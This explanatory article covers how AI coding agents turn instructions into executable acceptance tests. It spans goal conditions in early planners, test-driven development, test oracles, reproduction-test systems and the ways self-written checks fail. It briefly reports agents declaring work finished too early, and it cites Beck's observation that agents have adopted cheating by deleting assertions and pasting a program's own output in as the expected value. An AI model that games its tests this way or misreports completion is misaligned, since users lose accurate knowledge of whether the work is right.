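# AI agents that write their own acceptance tests

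## What is an executable acceptance test, and why would an agent need one?

An acceptance test is a check meant to decide whether finished work does what the requester asked. If the check is a program, anyone can run it and get a verdict of pass or fail without reading the work, and the test is then executable. Coding agents can write such tests for themselves. A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model tools, instructions and feedback, so that it can read files, edit code and run commands. Suppose a shop owner tells one to "leave cancelled orders out of the monthly total". Before touching the code, the agent might write this:

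```python
def test_total_leaves_out_cancelled_orders():
    orders = [Order(amount=40), Order(amount=25, cancelled=True)]
    assert monthly_total(orders) == 40
```

The agent then works on the shop's software until the last line holds. The test is appealing because it gives the agent a definite way to tell whether it may stop. Long before language models existed, researchers who built agents took some test of this kind for granted, and their designs show what it contributes.

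### Goals as conditions

A goal condition is a test of the state of the world that says whether an agent has reached its goal, whatever plan it followed. One of the clearest examples belongs to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planning program for robots that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented in *STRIPS*. The program describes the world as a set of logical statements, the world model. It searches for a sequence of operators, such as going somewhere or pushing something, that turns the starting model into one where a goal formula is provably true. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note on *STRIPS*, give the task "push a box to place b" as an example. Once box B1 has arrived, the test comes down to two lines:

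```
World model:  BOX(B1), AT(B1, b)
Goal:         ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))
```

The goal reads "there is some u that is a box and is at b". A theorem prover adds the negation of the goal to the world model and looks for a contradiction. Here it finds one at once, with B1 in place of u, so the planner concludes that the goal holds and ends the search. If the prover finds no contradiction within a set amount of effort, the planner uses the clauses left over from the attempted proof as a "difference" between the model and the goal, which helps it select the next operator. The goal omits the verb "push", so a box that was at b from the beginning would satisfy it with an empty plan. The proof depends on an accurate world model, because STRIPS runs it on a description of the room before the robot has moved anything.

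Many later agent platforms had no such test. Designers of belief-desire-intention systems describe an agent by its beliefs about the world, the states it wants and the plans it has committed to. In these systems, a goal was usually just an event that triggered a plan, which spared the agent long deliberation in fast-changing surroundings. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that an agent that holds only a procedure cannot check whether it has achieved anything. The paper proposed the construct Goal(s, P, f), which reads "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The agent pursues the goal until s or f becomes true. If s becomes true partway through a plan, the agent drops the rest of the plan and counts the goal as a success. If the plan finishes and neither condition holds, the agent keeps trying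 from its current state.

Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. If someone moves the chair, the cat looks for another route because it still wants the food. If someone moves the food instead, the cat reaches the table as planned but finds nothing to eat, so it hasn't achieved its goal even though its plan succeeded. However, they define the success condition s and the failure condition f over the agent's beliefs, so a cat that mistook an empty plate for a full one would stop there, believing it had achieved its goal.

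### What a prompted agent has instead

A language-model agent typically starts from a sentence and finishes when the model decides to reply instead of taking another action. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes a description of this loop by the team behind Claude, Anthropic's model. The agent gathers context, acts, checks its work, repeats if needed, and hands back "something it believes works". In Winikoff and colleagues' notation, the agent makes up its plans, P, as it goes along, and its success condition, s, is whatever the model takes the sentence to mean when it stops.

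An agent can make that judgement too early or too late. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that on long projects, a fresh instance of the agent would see that earlier instances had made progress and declare the job finished. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up prematurely as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once, though it gives this as an example of how quickly such observations become outdated. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation on 100 research tasks, one run of the model Qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, having written a hypothesis but no experiment code. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes the opposite error, which it calls a "termination miss", where agents keep working after producing their final answer.

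Doing a task and knowing that it is done are partly separate abilities. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models through 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses. The models saw only camera images, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task by reporting its outcome. The researchers scored whether the house had reached the required state, and whether the model had also reported that state correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.3 points, so not all models have this weakness. Coding agents can also run the program and read its output, an advantage that Chen and colleagues deliberately withheld from the models they tested.

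Such feedback helps only if it concerns the goal. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot, and each agent announced when it was done. A hidden program then checked the physical result. Agents succeeded in 184 of 675 attempts, and the best configuration, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. In some failed runs, the robot had completed its commanded motions, but the objects were not where the task required them.

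Some tools now put an explicit condition back into the loop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can state a completion condition with the /goal command. After each turn, a model checks whether the condition holds and, if it does not, starts the agent on another turn. The goal also ends if the model judges it impossible, much as f would end it. This restores the structure of Goal(s, P, f), but a language model still evaluates s. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), which studies agents that store explicit graphs of goals and subgoals, describes the same limitation. Such a graph makes an agent's reasoning auditable only to the extent that the model reliably recognises when a goal is satisfied, and the paper recommends verifying outcomes in the environment itself for high-stakes uses. For software, the obvious way to do that is to run a test.

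### The test-driven cycle

Programmers had worked out a routine for this well before there were agents to follow it. In test-driven development, which Kent Beck set out in a 2002 book, the test comes before the code. Beck (2023), in *Canon TDD*, restates the procedure:

1. List the scenarios in which the new behaviour should work.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a runnable test.
3. Change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass.
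4. Tidy the design if it needs it, which programmers call refactoring.
5. Return to the second step until the list is empty.

The common shorthand is red, green, refactor, after the colours testing tools use for failure and success. The red step is running the new test before the code exists, to confirm that it fails for the expected reason. A test that already passes cannot show that the coming work made any difference. A failing test also needs checking. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that do not compile, tests that fail because the environment is broken, and tests that fail because they expose the reported defect. All three appear red, but only the third gives any information about the goal.

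Some critics complain that the method gives them no way to know when they are done. Beck answers that work ends when the list is empty. He also names some ways of cheating, including two that agents have since adopted: deleting assertions (the lines that state what must be true) and pasting the program's own output into the test as the expected value. The second, he writes, "defeats double checking", which is much of the method's value.

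A unit test checks one small part of a program, such as a single function, whereas an acceptance test checks the behaviour the requester cares about. Praphamontripong (2024), in course material at the University of Virginia, describes how the two levels can be combined: the programmer first writes a functional test of what the user should see, then repeats a short cycle of unit test and code until the functional test passes. A regression test checks that existing behaviour still works after a change. A reproduction test fails while a reported bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed, after which it can stay in the test suite as a regression test.

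These purposes matter when an agent offers passing tests as proof that it has finished. In the shop example, the function `monthly_total` could be correct while the owner's sales page still calls an older function that counts cancelled orders. The unit test would pass, but the owner would see the wrong figure. So the small program at the start of this section is an acceptance test only if the owner's request was about that function.

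### Where the right answer comes from

Writing the inputs for that test takes no special knowledge, but coming up with the number 40 is difficult. Software researchers call the source of the right answer, which a tester compares with the result, a test oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. His 1981 definition, reproduced by the testing consultancy DevelopSense, requires "an external mechanism" for checking output. His examples include tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements.

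*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collects 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by where the correct answer comes from. The largest group, 317, relies on a formal specification, which most industrial projects do not have. Another 245 derive the answer from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program, which works well for regression tests but poorly for new behaviour. In 76 the oracle is implicit, such as the rule that almost no program should crash, but this would not catch a program that runs normally and wrongly totals the orders as 65. The remaining 56 address cases with no automatic oracle, where a person must judge the output. Barr and colleagues observe that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically had not helped determine whether the resulting outputs were right.

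People are usable oracles because they know things nobody wrote down. For example, a shop owner may know at once, from how she files her taxes, whether an order placed in March and cancelled in April belongs in the March total, but her sentence doesn't specify this. An agent that writes the test must choose an answer, and it will probably write the code on the same assumption, so the test won't reveal the mistake if the choice is wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend recording separately who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output, and what validates that expectation. They note that having a model generate several candidate answers and keeping the most common one gives some assurance, but the candidates may share a misconception.

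### False passes and false fails

Barr and colleagues define an oracle's errors by comparing it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can consult except in trivial cases. A real oracle D is sound if every observed program behaviour *a* that it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts every correct behaviour (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general, no oracle can be both. An unsound acceptance test can produce false passes, and an incomplete one can produce false fails.

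| | Goal met | Goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | Correct pass: the agent stops with the work done | False pass: the agent stops too early |
| **Check fails** | False fail: the agent goes on changing work that was right | Correct fail: the agent goes on working |

The shop test can produce either a false pass or a false fail. Code that ignores every order under 30 would pass, because the cancelled order is worth 25. The test's expected answer is correct, but the test has no case that would expose this fault. A correct solution that put the sum in a function named `total_for_month` would fail, because the test looks for `monthly_total`. Someone can see a false fail and investigate it, but a false pass looks the same as success.

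Tests by experienced programmers contain such errors too, as a widely used benchmark shows. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, chosen after software developers screened a larger collection for unclear descriptions and unfair tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It measures the share of issues an agent resolves. To resolve an issue, the agent's code must pass tests the agent never sees: some that failed until the project's developers fixed the issue, and regression tests that passed both before and after the fix.

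Despite the screening, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. In one of them, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so many valid solutions fail before any test of their behaviour runs. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could recall the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and it stopped publishing scores. Epoch AI, a research group that still runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Results on the benchmark are more useful for comparing two ways of working with the same model than for measuring how good that model is.

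Those hidden tests had faults, but they came from someone other than the agent under test. A programmer likewise supplied the formula in STRIPS and the condition s in Goal(s, P, f). Early work on test-driven code generation also used tests from outside the model. *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) gave language models tests that people had written and told them not to change those tests when repairing failed code. An agent that writes its own acceptance test has no such outside source. It derives both the goal condition and the work from the same reading of the same sentence, so the resulting check may give it a goal condition it can trust, or may only move the possible error from the work to the check.

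## How does an agent turn an instruction into checks it can run?

Suppose a shop owner tells a coding agent to "add a discount code that takes 10% off orders over $100." To turn this instruction into a check that a computer can run, the agent has to choose some orders, work out what each should cost, and find a place in the shop's software where it can observe the price. Liang and colleagues recommend three questions about a test's input, its expected output and how that output is validated, and these apply to any check the agent produces.

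### One instruction, four checks

The simplest check is a pair of input-output examples. Below, `price` is the function the agent is about to write, and TENOFF is a name the agent made up for the code. Amounts are in cents, with an underscore where the decimal point would go, which Python ignores.

```python
def test_examples():
    assert price(120_00, code="TENOFF") == 108_00
    assert price(100_00, code="TENOFF") == 100_00
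```

Suppose the instruction is to take 10% off orders over $100, and the agent writes two checks, that a $120 order costs $108 and that a $100 order still costs $100. The second check catches the common mistake of discounting an order of exactly $100. However, a program that takes a flat $12 off every order over $100 passes both checks. A third check, such as a $200 order costing $180, would catch that error, but the agent has to think of it.

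In property-based testing, the agent instead writes a rule that must hold for every order, and a testing library supplies the orders. This version is for the Python library Hypothesis:

```python
@given(integers(min_value=0, max_value=10_000_00))
def test_every_order(subtotal):
    total = price(subtotal, code="TENOFF")
    if subtotal <= 100_00:
        assert total == subtotal
    else:
        assert abs(10 * total - 9 * subtotal) < 10   # within a cent of 90%
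```

The library runs the test on many randomly chosen subtotals between $0 and $10,000. The flat $12 discount fails almost immediately, because it is right only for orders close to $120. The slip at exactly $100 will probably go undetected, because only one of about a million possible subtotals triggers it. The rule also has to be strong enough to exclude wrong programs. "The total never exceeds the subtotal" is too weak, because it also holds for a program that never gives a discount.

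A contract attaches the rule to the function. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) defines a contract as a precondition, which specifies the inputs the contract covers, and a postcondition, which specifies what the output must be for a given input.

```python
def price_with_contract(subtotal, code=None):
    if subtotal < 0:
        raise ValueError("precondition failed")
    total = price(subtotal, code)
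    if code == "TENOFF" and subtotal > 100_00:
        assert abs(10 * total - 9 * subtotal) < 10   # postcondition
    else:
        assert total == subtotal                     # postcondition
    return total
```

A contract doesn't supply inputs to run the code on. If the shop runs this version in production, the inputs come from customers, and the first $100 order exposes the mistake at checkout. A software verifier can check the code before then by searching for an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition, or by trying to prove that none exists.

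Richter and Wehrheim show why both the precondition and the postcondition matter, using a function that should return the largest prime factor of a number *n*. The programmer assumed that *n* would be greater than 1 and not itself prime. An earlier method asked a language model for only a postcondition, and the model produced a formula requiring the result to be a prime factor of *n*. When the researchers gave this formula to the verifier CrossHair, it reported a false fail for a correct program at *n* = 1, an input the programmer never meant to allow. The formula also didn't require the factor to be the largest, so a program that returned 2 for 12 would get a false pass.

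Finally, the agent can write an end-to-end scenario, which someone or something carries out through the shop's own pages:

```
Feature:   discount code at checkout
Steps:     put a $120 lamp in the basket; open the checkout page;
           type TENOFF into the code field; click "Apply"
Expected:  the page shows a total of $108.00
```

This is the only one of the four checks that would fail if the checkout page had no field for the code. It covers only one order, runs slowly, and gives little indication of which part of the program is at fault. It could also fail when the program is correct, for instance if the shop adds shipping to the displayed total.

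The table compares how the four checks would respond to four mistakes.

| Mistake | Examples | Property | Contract in production | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program takes a flat $12 off | Missed | Caught | Caught at the first large order not close to $120 | Missed |
| The program discounts orders of exactly $100 | Caught | Probably missed | Caught at the first $100 order | Missed |
| The checkout page never calls the new function | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
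| The owner wanted $100 orders included | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An agent can deal with the first three mistakes by writing more than one kind of check. More checks do not help with the last mistake, because they would all be based on the agent's reading of "over". A program that did what the owner wanted would even fail the examples.

### What the instruction leaves open

"Over $100" at least has a usual meaning. The instruction gives no guidance at all on several other points:

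- **Tax and shipping.** The $100 threshold could apply before or after the shop adds them.
- **Rounding.** Ten percent off $100.05 leaves $90.045. Rounding half a cent up gives $90.05, and rounding it to the nearest even cent gives $90.04. If the order consists of three items at $33.35 and the shop rounds each one up separately, the customer pays $90.06.
- **Two codes at once.** With two 10% codes, a $120 order could cost $108 (only one counts), $97.20 (one after the other) or $96 (20% off). On a $105 order, the first code brings the price down to $94.50, and the order may or may not still count as "over $100" for the second.
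- **The code itself.** The owner did not specify its name, its expiry date, whether a customer can use it twice, or whether it applies to goods already on sale.

An agent can settle such a point by accident. The property test above allows a total to differ from 90% of the original by less than one cent, so it would fail a shop that rounds each item separately and charges $90.06. The agent chose that tolerance for convenience, but in doing so it made a decision about the shop's prices.

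The agent could ask the owner or look for evidence in the repository, which holds the project's code, tests and documentation. If a shop already has gift vouchers, its repository probably contains a function that rounds prices and a rule about combining offers.

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of software issues lack essential elements such as steps to reproduce the problem or criteria for validating a fix. In its example from the web framework Django, an issue did not specify the encoding for files ending in ".Z". An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that the encoding was called "Z", and its fix was wrong. The paper's system, also called REAgent, had the same model search the code first and write down what it found, including the correct type, "application/x-compress". The model then produced a correct fix.

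REAgent starts from the issue and follows the links between pieces of code until it has enough context. It then writes a requirement by filling in a form with nine headings, including the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and the criteria for success. To assess the requirement, another agent produces a trial fix and runs reproduction and regression tests on it. If the results are poor, REAgent looks for a defect in the requirement and revises it. However, the reproduction tests come from the same requirement they help to assess, so they could miss a wrong guess in it.

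### Tests from bug reports

A bug report gives an agent more to work with than a feature request, because the agent can already run the faulty code. The agent tries to write a reproduction test, which should fail while the bug exists and pass once it is fixed. Before a fix exists, the agent can confirm only that the test fails.

LIBRO, an early system for this task, comes from Kang, Yoon and Yoo (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers*. One of their examples is a complaint about a Java mathematics library. Some of its "equals" methods return true when both arguments are NaN, the special value for "not a number", which contradicts an IEEE standard. The report includes no code, but from it the model Codex wrote this line, along with a similar one for another number type:

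```java
assertFalse(MathUtils.equals(Double.NaN, Double.NaN));
```

LIBRO has the model generate 50 tests per bug report. It puts each test into the existing test file whose vocabulary is most similar, adds missing imports, and runs it on the faulty program. It discards tests that don't compile or that pass. It then groups the remaining tests by error message, on the theory that if many independently generated tests fail in the same way, they probably reproduce the reported bug.

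A failing test is weak evidence on its own that a bug has been reproduced. Kang and colleagues tried LIBRO on 750 bugs. For 570 of them, at least one generated test failed on the faulty program, but only 251 of those bugs had a test that also passed on the developers' fixed version. Agreement among tests helped to identify the genuine reproductions. When LIBRO put forward only bugs for which at least two tests failed identically, 63% of them had been reproduced. Requiring more than ten such tests raised this to 84% but excluded more than half of the bugs LIBRO had reproduced.

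AssertFlip, by Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), approaches the problem from the other side. To rule out failures that have nothing to do with the bug, it first has the model write a test that passes on the faulty program, and only then inverts it. Suppose the finished shop wrongly discounts orders of exactly $100, and the owner reports this:

```python
assert price(100_00, code="TENOFF") == 90_00    # passes while the bug is present
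assert price(100_00, code="TENOFF") == 100_00   # inverted: fails until the fix
```

The full procedure has these steps:

1. The model plans how to demonstrate the bug, given the report and the code that another tool has identified as suspect.
2. It writes a test that passes on the faulty program, and revises it up to ten times if errors occur.
3. It changes the assertions, and as little else as possible, so that the test requires the correct behaviour.
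4. AssertFlip runs the inverted test, and a separate prompt asks the model whether the failure matches the report.
5. If the answer is no, or the model never produced a passing test, the model starts again with a new plan, up to ten times.

Khatib and colleagues tested this on SWT-Bench Verified, which uses 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified but asks for a test instead of a fix. The benchmark runs each test before and after the project's real fix. With GPT-4o, AssertFlip succeeded on 43.6% of the issues. When the researchers asked for failing tests directly but kept the rest of the procedure, the figure was 24.2%. AssertFlip withheld its test on 107 issues, so 58% of the tests it offered were right.

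The passing test confirms that the code runs and that the program misbehaves as reported. When the model inverts the assertion, it takes the new expected value of $100 from the report, and the passing test doesn't show whether that value is correct, so the clarity of the report matters. In a smaller collection, AssertFlip succeeded on 45.5% of the issues that human reviewers had approved for the Verified set and on 31.4% of the others.

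Some systems use other ways to tell whether a test fails for the right reason. Issue2Test, by Nashid, Pradel and colleagues (2025), has the model propose several possible causes of the bug and write a test for each. It keeps revising the tests until the model judges that one fails for the reason in the report. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (2025) describes e-Otter++, which has a model write several candidate fixes in place of the missing one and uses them to choose among its tests. Passing on these imperfect fixes helped predict whether a test would pass on the real one, though the candidates are still guesses based on the same report.

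More recent systems explore the project more like a developer would. ReProAgent, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), locates the suspect code, traces how the failure arises, studies existing tests to plan a new one, then writes and runs it. In one Django issue, a message saved with an empty label came back with no label at all. ReProAgent's test saved and reloaded such a message and checked that the label was still empty text rather than missing. ReProAgent succeeded on 70.3% of SWT-Bench Verified and cost an average of $0.14 per issue. On *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which covers several programming languages, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 57.94% with the MOpenHands agent.

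*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 failed tests by cause. The tests came from AssertFlip and another agent, OpenHands, each running on two small OpenAI models. Mechanical failures, such as a wrong file path or misuse of a library, and faulty implementations, such as a wrong input or assertion, were more common than misunderstood requirements. But the bug reports had passed a human screening for clarity, so misreadings may be more frequent with an unscreened one-line request like the shop owner's.

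### Scenario tests for a whole web application

An agent asked to build an entire website has no faulty program to run and no existing test to imitate. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Wan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TDDev, a system that writes scenario tests before any code exists. It prompts a language model to describe possible users of the site and what each wants to do. For a food-sharing site, these might be a coordinator who posts available food and a recipient who searches for it nearby. The model turns each goal into a feature, a list of steps and an expected result on the page, much like the lamp scenario above. The user can review and change these tests before work begins.

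TDDev uses a language model as the tester because a fixed script could not carry out the scenarios without knowing in advance what the buttons will be called or where they will be. The tester reads a structured description of the page as the browser displays it, chooses an action such as a click, observes the result, and repeats this until it can return a verdict of pass, fail or partial. If the test does not pass, TDDev sends the coding agent a report of what the tester tried, where it got stuck and what it saw. For example, the tester might report that the login form had fields for an email address and a password but no submit button.

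Wan and colleagues compared four ways of working:

- **Baseline:** the agent gets the requirements and makes one attempt, without TDDev's testing tools.
- **Agentic:** the agent has tools for launching and testing the site, and decides when to use them and when to stop.
- **Whole-project:** the agent builds the entire site, and the system then runs up to five rounds of testing and repair.
- **Incremental:** the agent adds one feature at a time, with up to five attempts at each, and the system reruns every test that passed earlier.

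The scores below are the percentage of tests passed, with half credit for a partial pass. ClaudeSDK and OpenCode are the coding agents. The tasks in the first three rows come from WebGen-Bench, a set of website requests, and those in the last row come from ArtifactsBench, which contains many small games and animations.

| Agent and model | Baseline | Agentic | Whole-project | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
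| ClaudeSDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 65.8 | 49.1 | 31.5 |
| ClaudeSDK, Qwen-3.5 | 23.3 | 41.0 | 51.4 | 71.4 |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.5 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 50.7 | 45.7 |
| ClaudeSDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (ArtifactsBench) | 78.6 | 82.9 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The best way of working depended on the model. Sonnet tended to rewrite the whole application for each new feature, which destroyed features that already worked, so the incremental method barely improved its results. Qwen usually read the existing code and added to it, which suited that method. But Qwen used 108.7 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to reach 71.4% with the incremental method, compared with 4.5 million for the whole-project method.

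Wan and colleagues also found that the generated tests covered 57 of 62 reference features across ten applications. The tests missed a site's main navigation links, for example, which nothing in the short request implied. The tester then judged 20 working applications and 20 with a deliberate fault. It caught all 20 faults but wrongly failed five of the working applications. In one case, it looked for a calculator button labelled "Add", but the button showed a plus sign.

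There are several reasons to treat the large gains in the table with caution. The same underlying model wrote the tests, built the site and judged the result, and the tester that guided the repairs also scored the results. For the whole-project and incremental methods, each test was scored by its best verdict across five rounds, so a feature could count as working even if a later repair broke it. The paper describes a sample of 50 WebGen-Bench tasks, but its round-by-round results are averages over five applications. The experiment shows that agents can use browser feedback to satisfy this tester far more often, but it is weaker evidence of how much better the sites would be for users.

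### Writing the specification first

Some tools put a written specification between the instruction and the code. GitHub's toolkit, Spec Kit, divides a project into four phases (Spec, Plan, Tasks and Implement), and each phase produces a text file for the next. GitHub's launch post, *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), recommends tasks small enough to implement and test in isolation, "almost like a test-driven development process for your AI agent". The introduction to *Spec Kit* says that "specifications become executable", meaning that an agent generates a working program from them. They are not executable in the way a test is, because a text file cannot return pass or fail until someone turns its sentences into checks.

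Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services, automates more of that step. According to Kiro's documentation, each specification has three main files, for requirements, design and tasks. The requirements follow a fixed pattern, which for the discount code might read:

```
WHEN a customer applies a valid discount code to an order over $100,
THE SYSTEM SHALL reduce the order total by 10%.
```

Kiro extracts properties from such sentences, determines which of them it can test, and generates hundreds or thousands of random cases when the user chooses to run the tests. *Does your code match your spec?* calls these tests an "executable specification", and here the phrase means something that can pass or fail. For bug fixes, Kiro also records what the system "SHALL CONTINUE TO" do, and generates tests for both the fix and the behaviour that should not change. The main risk, which Kiro's documentation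 points out, is that a property that is too weak or wrong will pass while the program misbehaves.

Putting an instruction into the fixed pattern doesn't fill its gaps, so the requirement above is as vague about tax, rounding and second codes as the owner's sentence was. But the owner can read the requirement before the agent writes any code, and under Kiro's instructions, the user should review the requirements for completeness. A reader who knows the shop might notice that no line covers combining codes, which is easier to spot here than in a finished program.

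Anthropic's set-up for long-running agents, which it designed partly to stop agents from declaring a project finished too early, uses a list instead of a prose specification. A first session of the agent expands the user's request into a file of features, and every feature starts out marked as failing. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, the file had more than 200 entries. One for the discount code would look roughly like this:

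```json
{
  "description": "TENOFF takes 10% off an order over $100",
  "steps": ["put a $120 lamp in the basket", "apply TENOFF",
            "check that the total is $108.00"],
  "passes": false
}
```

Later sessions pick a feature, build it, try it out and change its status. A feature counts as unfinished until it has been checked, so progress elsewhere does not make the project look complete. This starting status resembles the red step of test-driven development, but the agent sets it without running anything. Each entry describes a test but is not yet a program, so the result depends on how carefully the agent carries out the steps.

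### Who supplied the answer?

The three questions about input, expected output and validation separate these methods more clearly than the form of the check does.

| System | Who proposed the input? | Who set the expected output? | What validated that expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBRO | The model | The model, from the bug report | Agreement among 50 attempts |
| AssertFlip | The model | The model, from the bug report | The model's comparison of the failure with the report |
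| e-Otter++ | The model | The model, from the bug report | Candidate fixes written by a model |
| TDDev | The model, through imagined users | The model, from the request | The user, if they review the tests |
| Kiro's property tests | A random generator | The model, from the requirements | The user, if they review the requirements |

A model sets the expected output in every row, although it has less to invent when it works from a detailed bug report than from a one-line request. Selecting tests on which several attempts agree filters out accidental errors, such as a test that fails because of a misspelled import, but not misconceptions the attempts share. If a model habitually rounds half a cent up, 50 tests for the $100.05 order may all require $90.05, even if the shop's owner has always rounded down.

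## How good are the checks that agents write?

A check is a small program, so it can contain mistakes. It should fail when the goal has not been met and pass when it has, and confirming both requires at least one incorrect program and one correct one. At the start of a task, an agent usually has only an incorrect one, the existing code. Researchers have both when they study tasks that people have already solved, so they can grade an agent's checks far more thoroughly than the agent can.

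### Failing for the right reason

The red step tests a check against the unfinished program. Suppose an agent has written a test that a $120 order costs $108 with the discount code TENOFF, and runs it before the function `price` exists:

```
ImportError: cannot import name 'price' from 'shop'
```

Every test that uses `price` would fail this way, including one that expected the order to cost $5. The agent learns more if it first adds a version of `price` that returns the subtotal unchanged:

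```
AssertionError: assert 12000 == 10800
```

This failure confirms that the test reaches the function and that the discount is missing. It doesn't confirm that $108 is the right price, since a test that expected $5 would also fail. A companion test, which checks that a $100 order still costs $100, already passes because the unfinished function returns every price unchanged. That test is meant to catch a mistake the agent hasn't made yet, so the red step can't validate it.

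In real projects, a test can fail for many reasons other than the bug it is meant to reproduce. Among the failed reproduction tests that Filippelli and colleagues classified, one stopped because the testing tool did not recognise a command-line option, and another because the file `reproduction.py` was not where the tool looked for it. A third case was harder to spot. The web framework Django crashed when loading data into a table whose name was also a keyword in the database language SQL. The generated test crashed too, but only because it never created the table.

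Issue2Test automates part of this diagnosis. In an example from Nashid and colleagues, its first test for another Django issue never ran because it defined a data model that belonged to no installed application. The system classified this as a compilation error and proposed two repairs. *Echo* (2026), which discusses the same Django issue, notes that bug reports rarely explain how to run a project's tests or what set-up they need, so an agent has to work this out before it can get a meaningful failure.

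*Multi-SWT-Bench* shows how much remains uncertain when a test written by a current model fails. Its researchers ran the agents' tests before and after each project's real fix, on 340 issues in eight programming languages. The table gives the percentage of issues that met each condition.

| Agent and model | A test fails before the fix | A test fails before and passes after | The same, and no test fails after |
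|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 65.3 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.8 | 53.2 | 43.5 |

In 89% of the cases where Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that failed before the fix, at least one such test passed after it. LIBRO, a 2022 system that used Codex, reached 44%, though on different bugs. The last column is stricter because it also counts tests that fail on the correct fix. An agent that relied on all its tests would reject the correct fix on many issues where one of its tests was right.

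### Agreement between programs and tests

An agent can also write many candidate programs and many tests, and look for agreement between them. The best-known version of this idea comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes 100 programs for a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
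3. It groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest score.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, this raised the share that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%.

One HumanEval problem shows why the method counts programs as well as tests. The task was to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. Counting tests alone would have favoured the wrong group, but multiplying the two counts gave the correct group a score of 13,298 against 6,780.

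The rule assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. A shared misconception violates the second assumption. Suppose a model writes nine programs for the instruction "add a discount code that takes 10% off orders over $100". Three take 10% off the whole order, as the owner intended. The other six take 10% off only the part above $100, so a $120 order costs $118. The model also writes six tests, one of which contains the same misreading.

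| Order and expected price | Three correct programs | Six mistaken programs |
|---|---|---|
| $50 costs $50 | Pass | Pass |
| $100 costs $100 | Pass | Pass |
| $120 costs $108 | Pass | Fail |
| $150 costs $135 | Pass | Fail |
| $200 costs $180 | Pass | Fail |
| $120 costs $118 | Fail | Pass |
| **Score** | 3 × 5 = 15 | 6 × 3 = 18 |

Mistaken programs can win even when five of six tests are correct. Chen and colleagues report a real case in which an ambiguously worded problem asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list. Four programs that added up the whole list passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138), and beat three correct programs that passed 158, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). With the weaker model code-cushman-001, the method failed to put a correct program in the top group for 53 of the 164 problems, even though the model had written one. The researchers attributed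 about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

*B4* (2024) analyses the rule mathematically and similarly concludes that it works when a large enough share of the programs are correct, but may fail otherwise. Agreement therefore helps most on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

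Using several different agents doesn't guarantee independent errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had various agents write programs in various languages from one specification, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-one of the programs failed at least once, and groups of them failed on exactly the same inputs, even across agents and languages. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many of them computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The specification was clear on this, so the shared error came from how the agents solved the problem.

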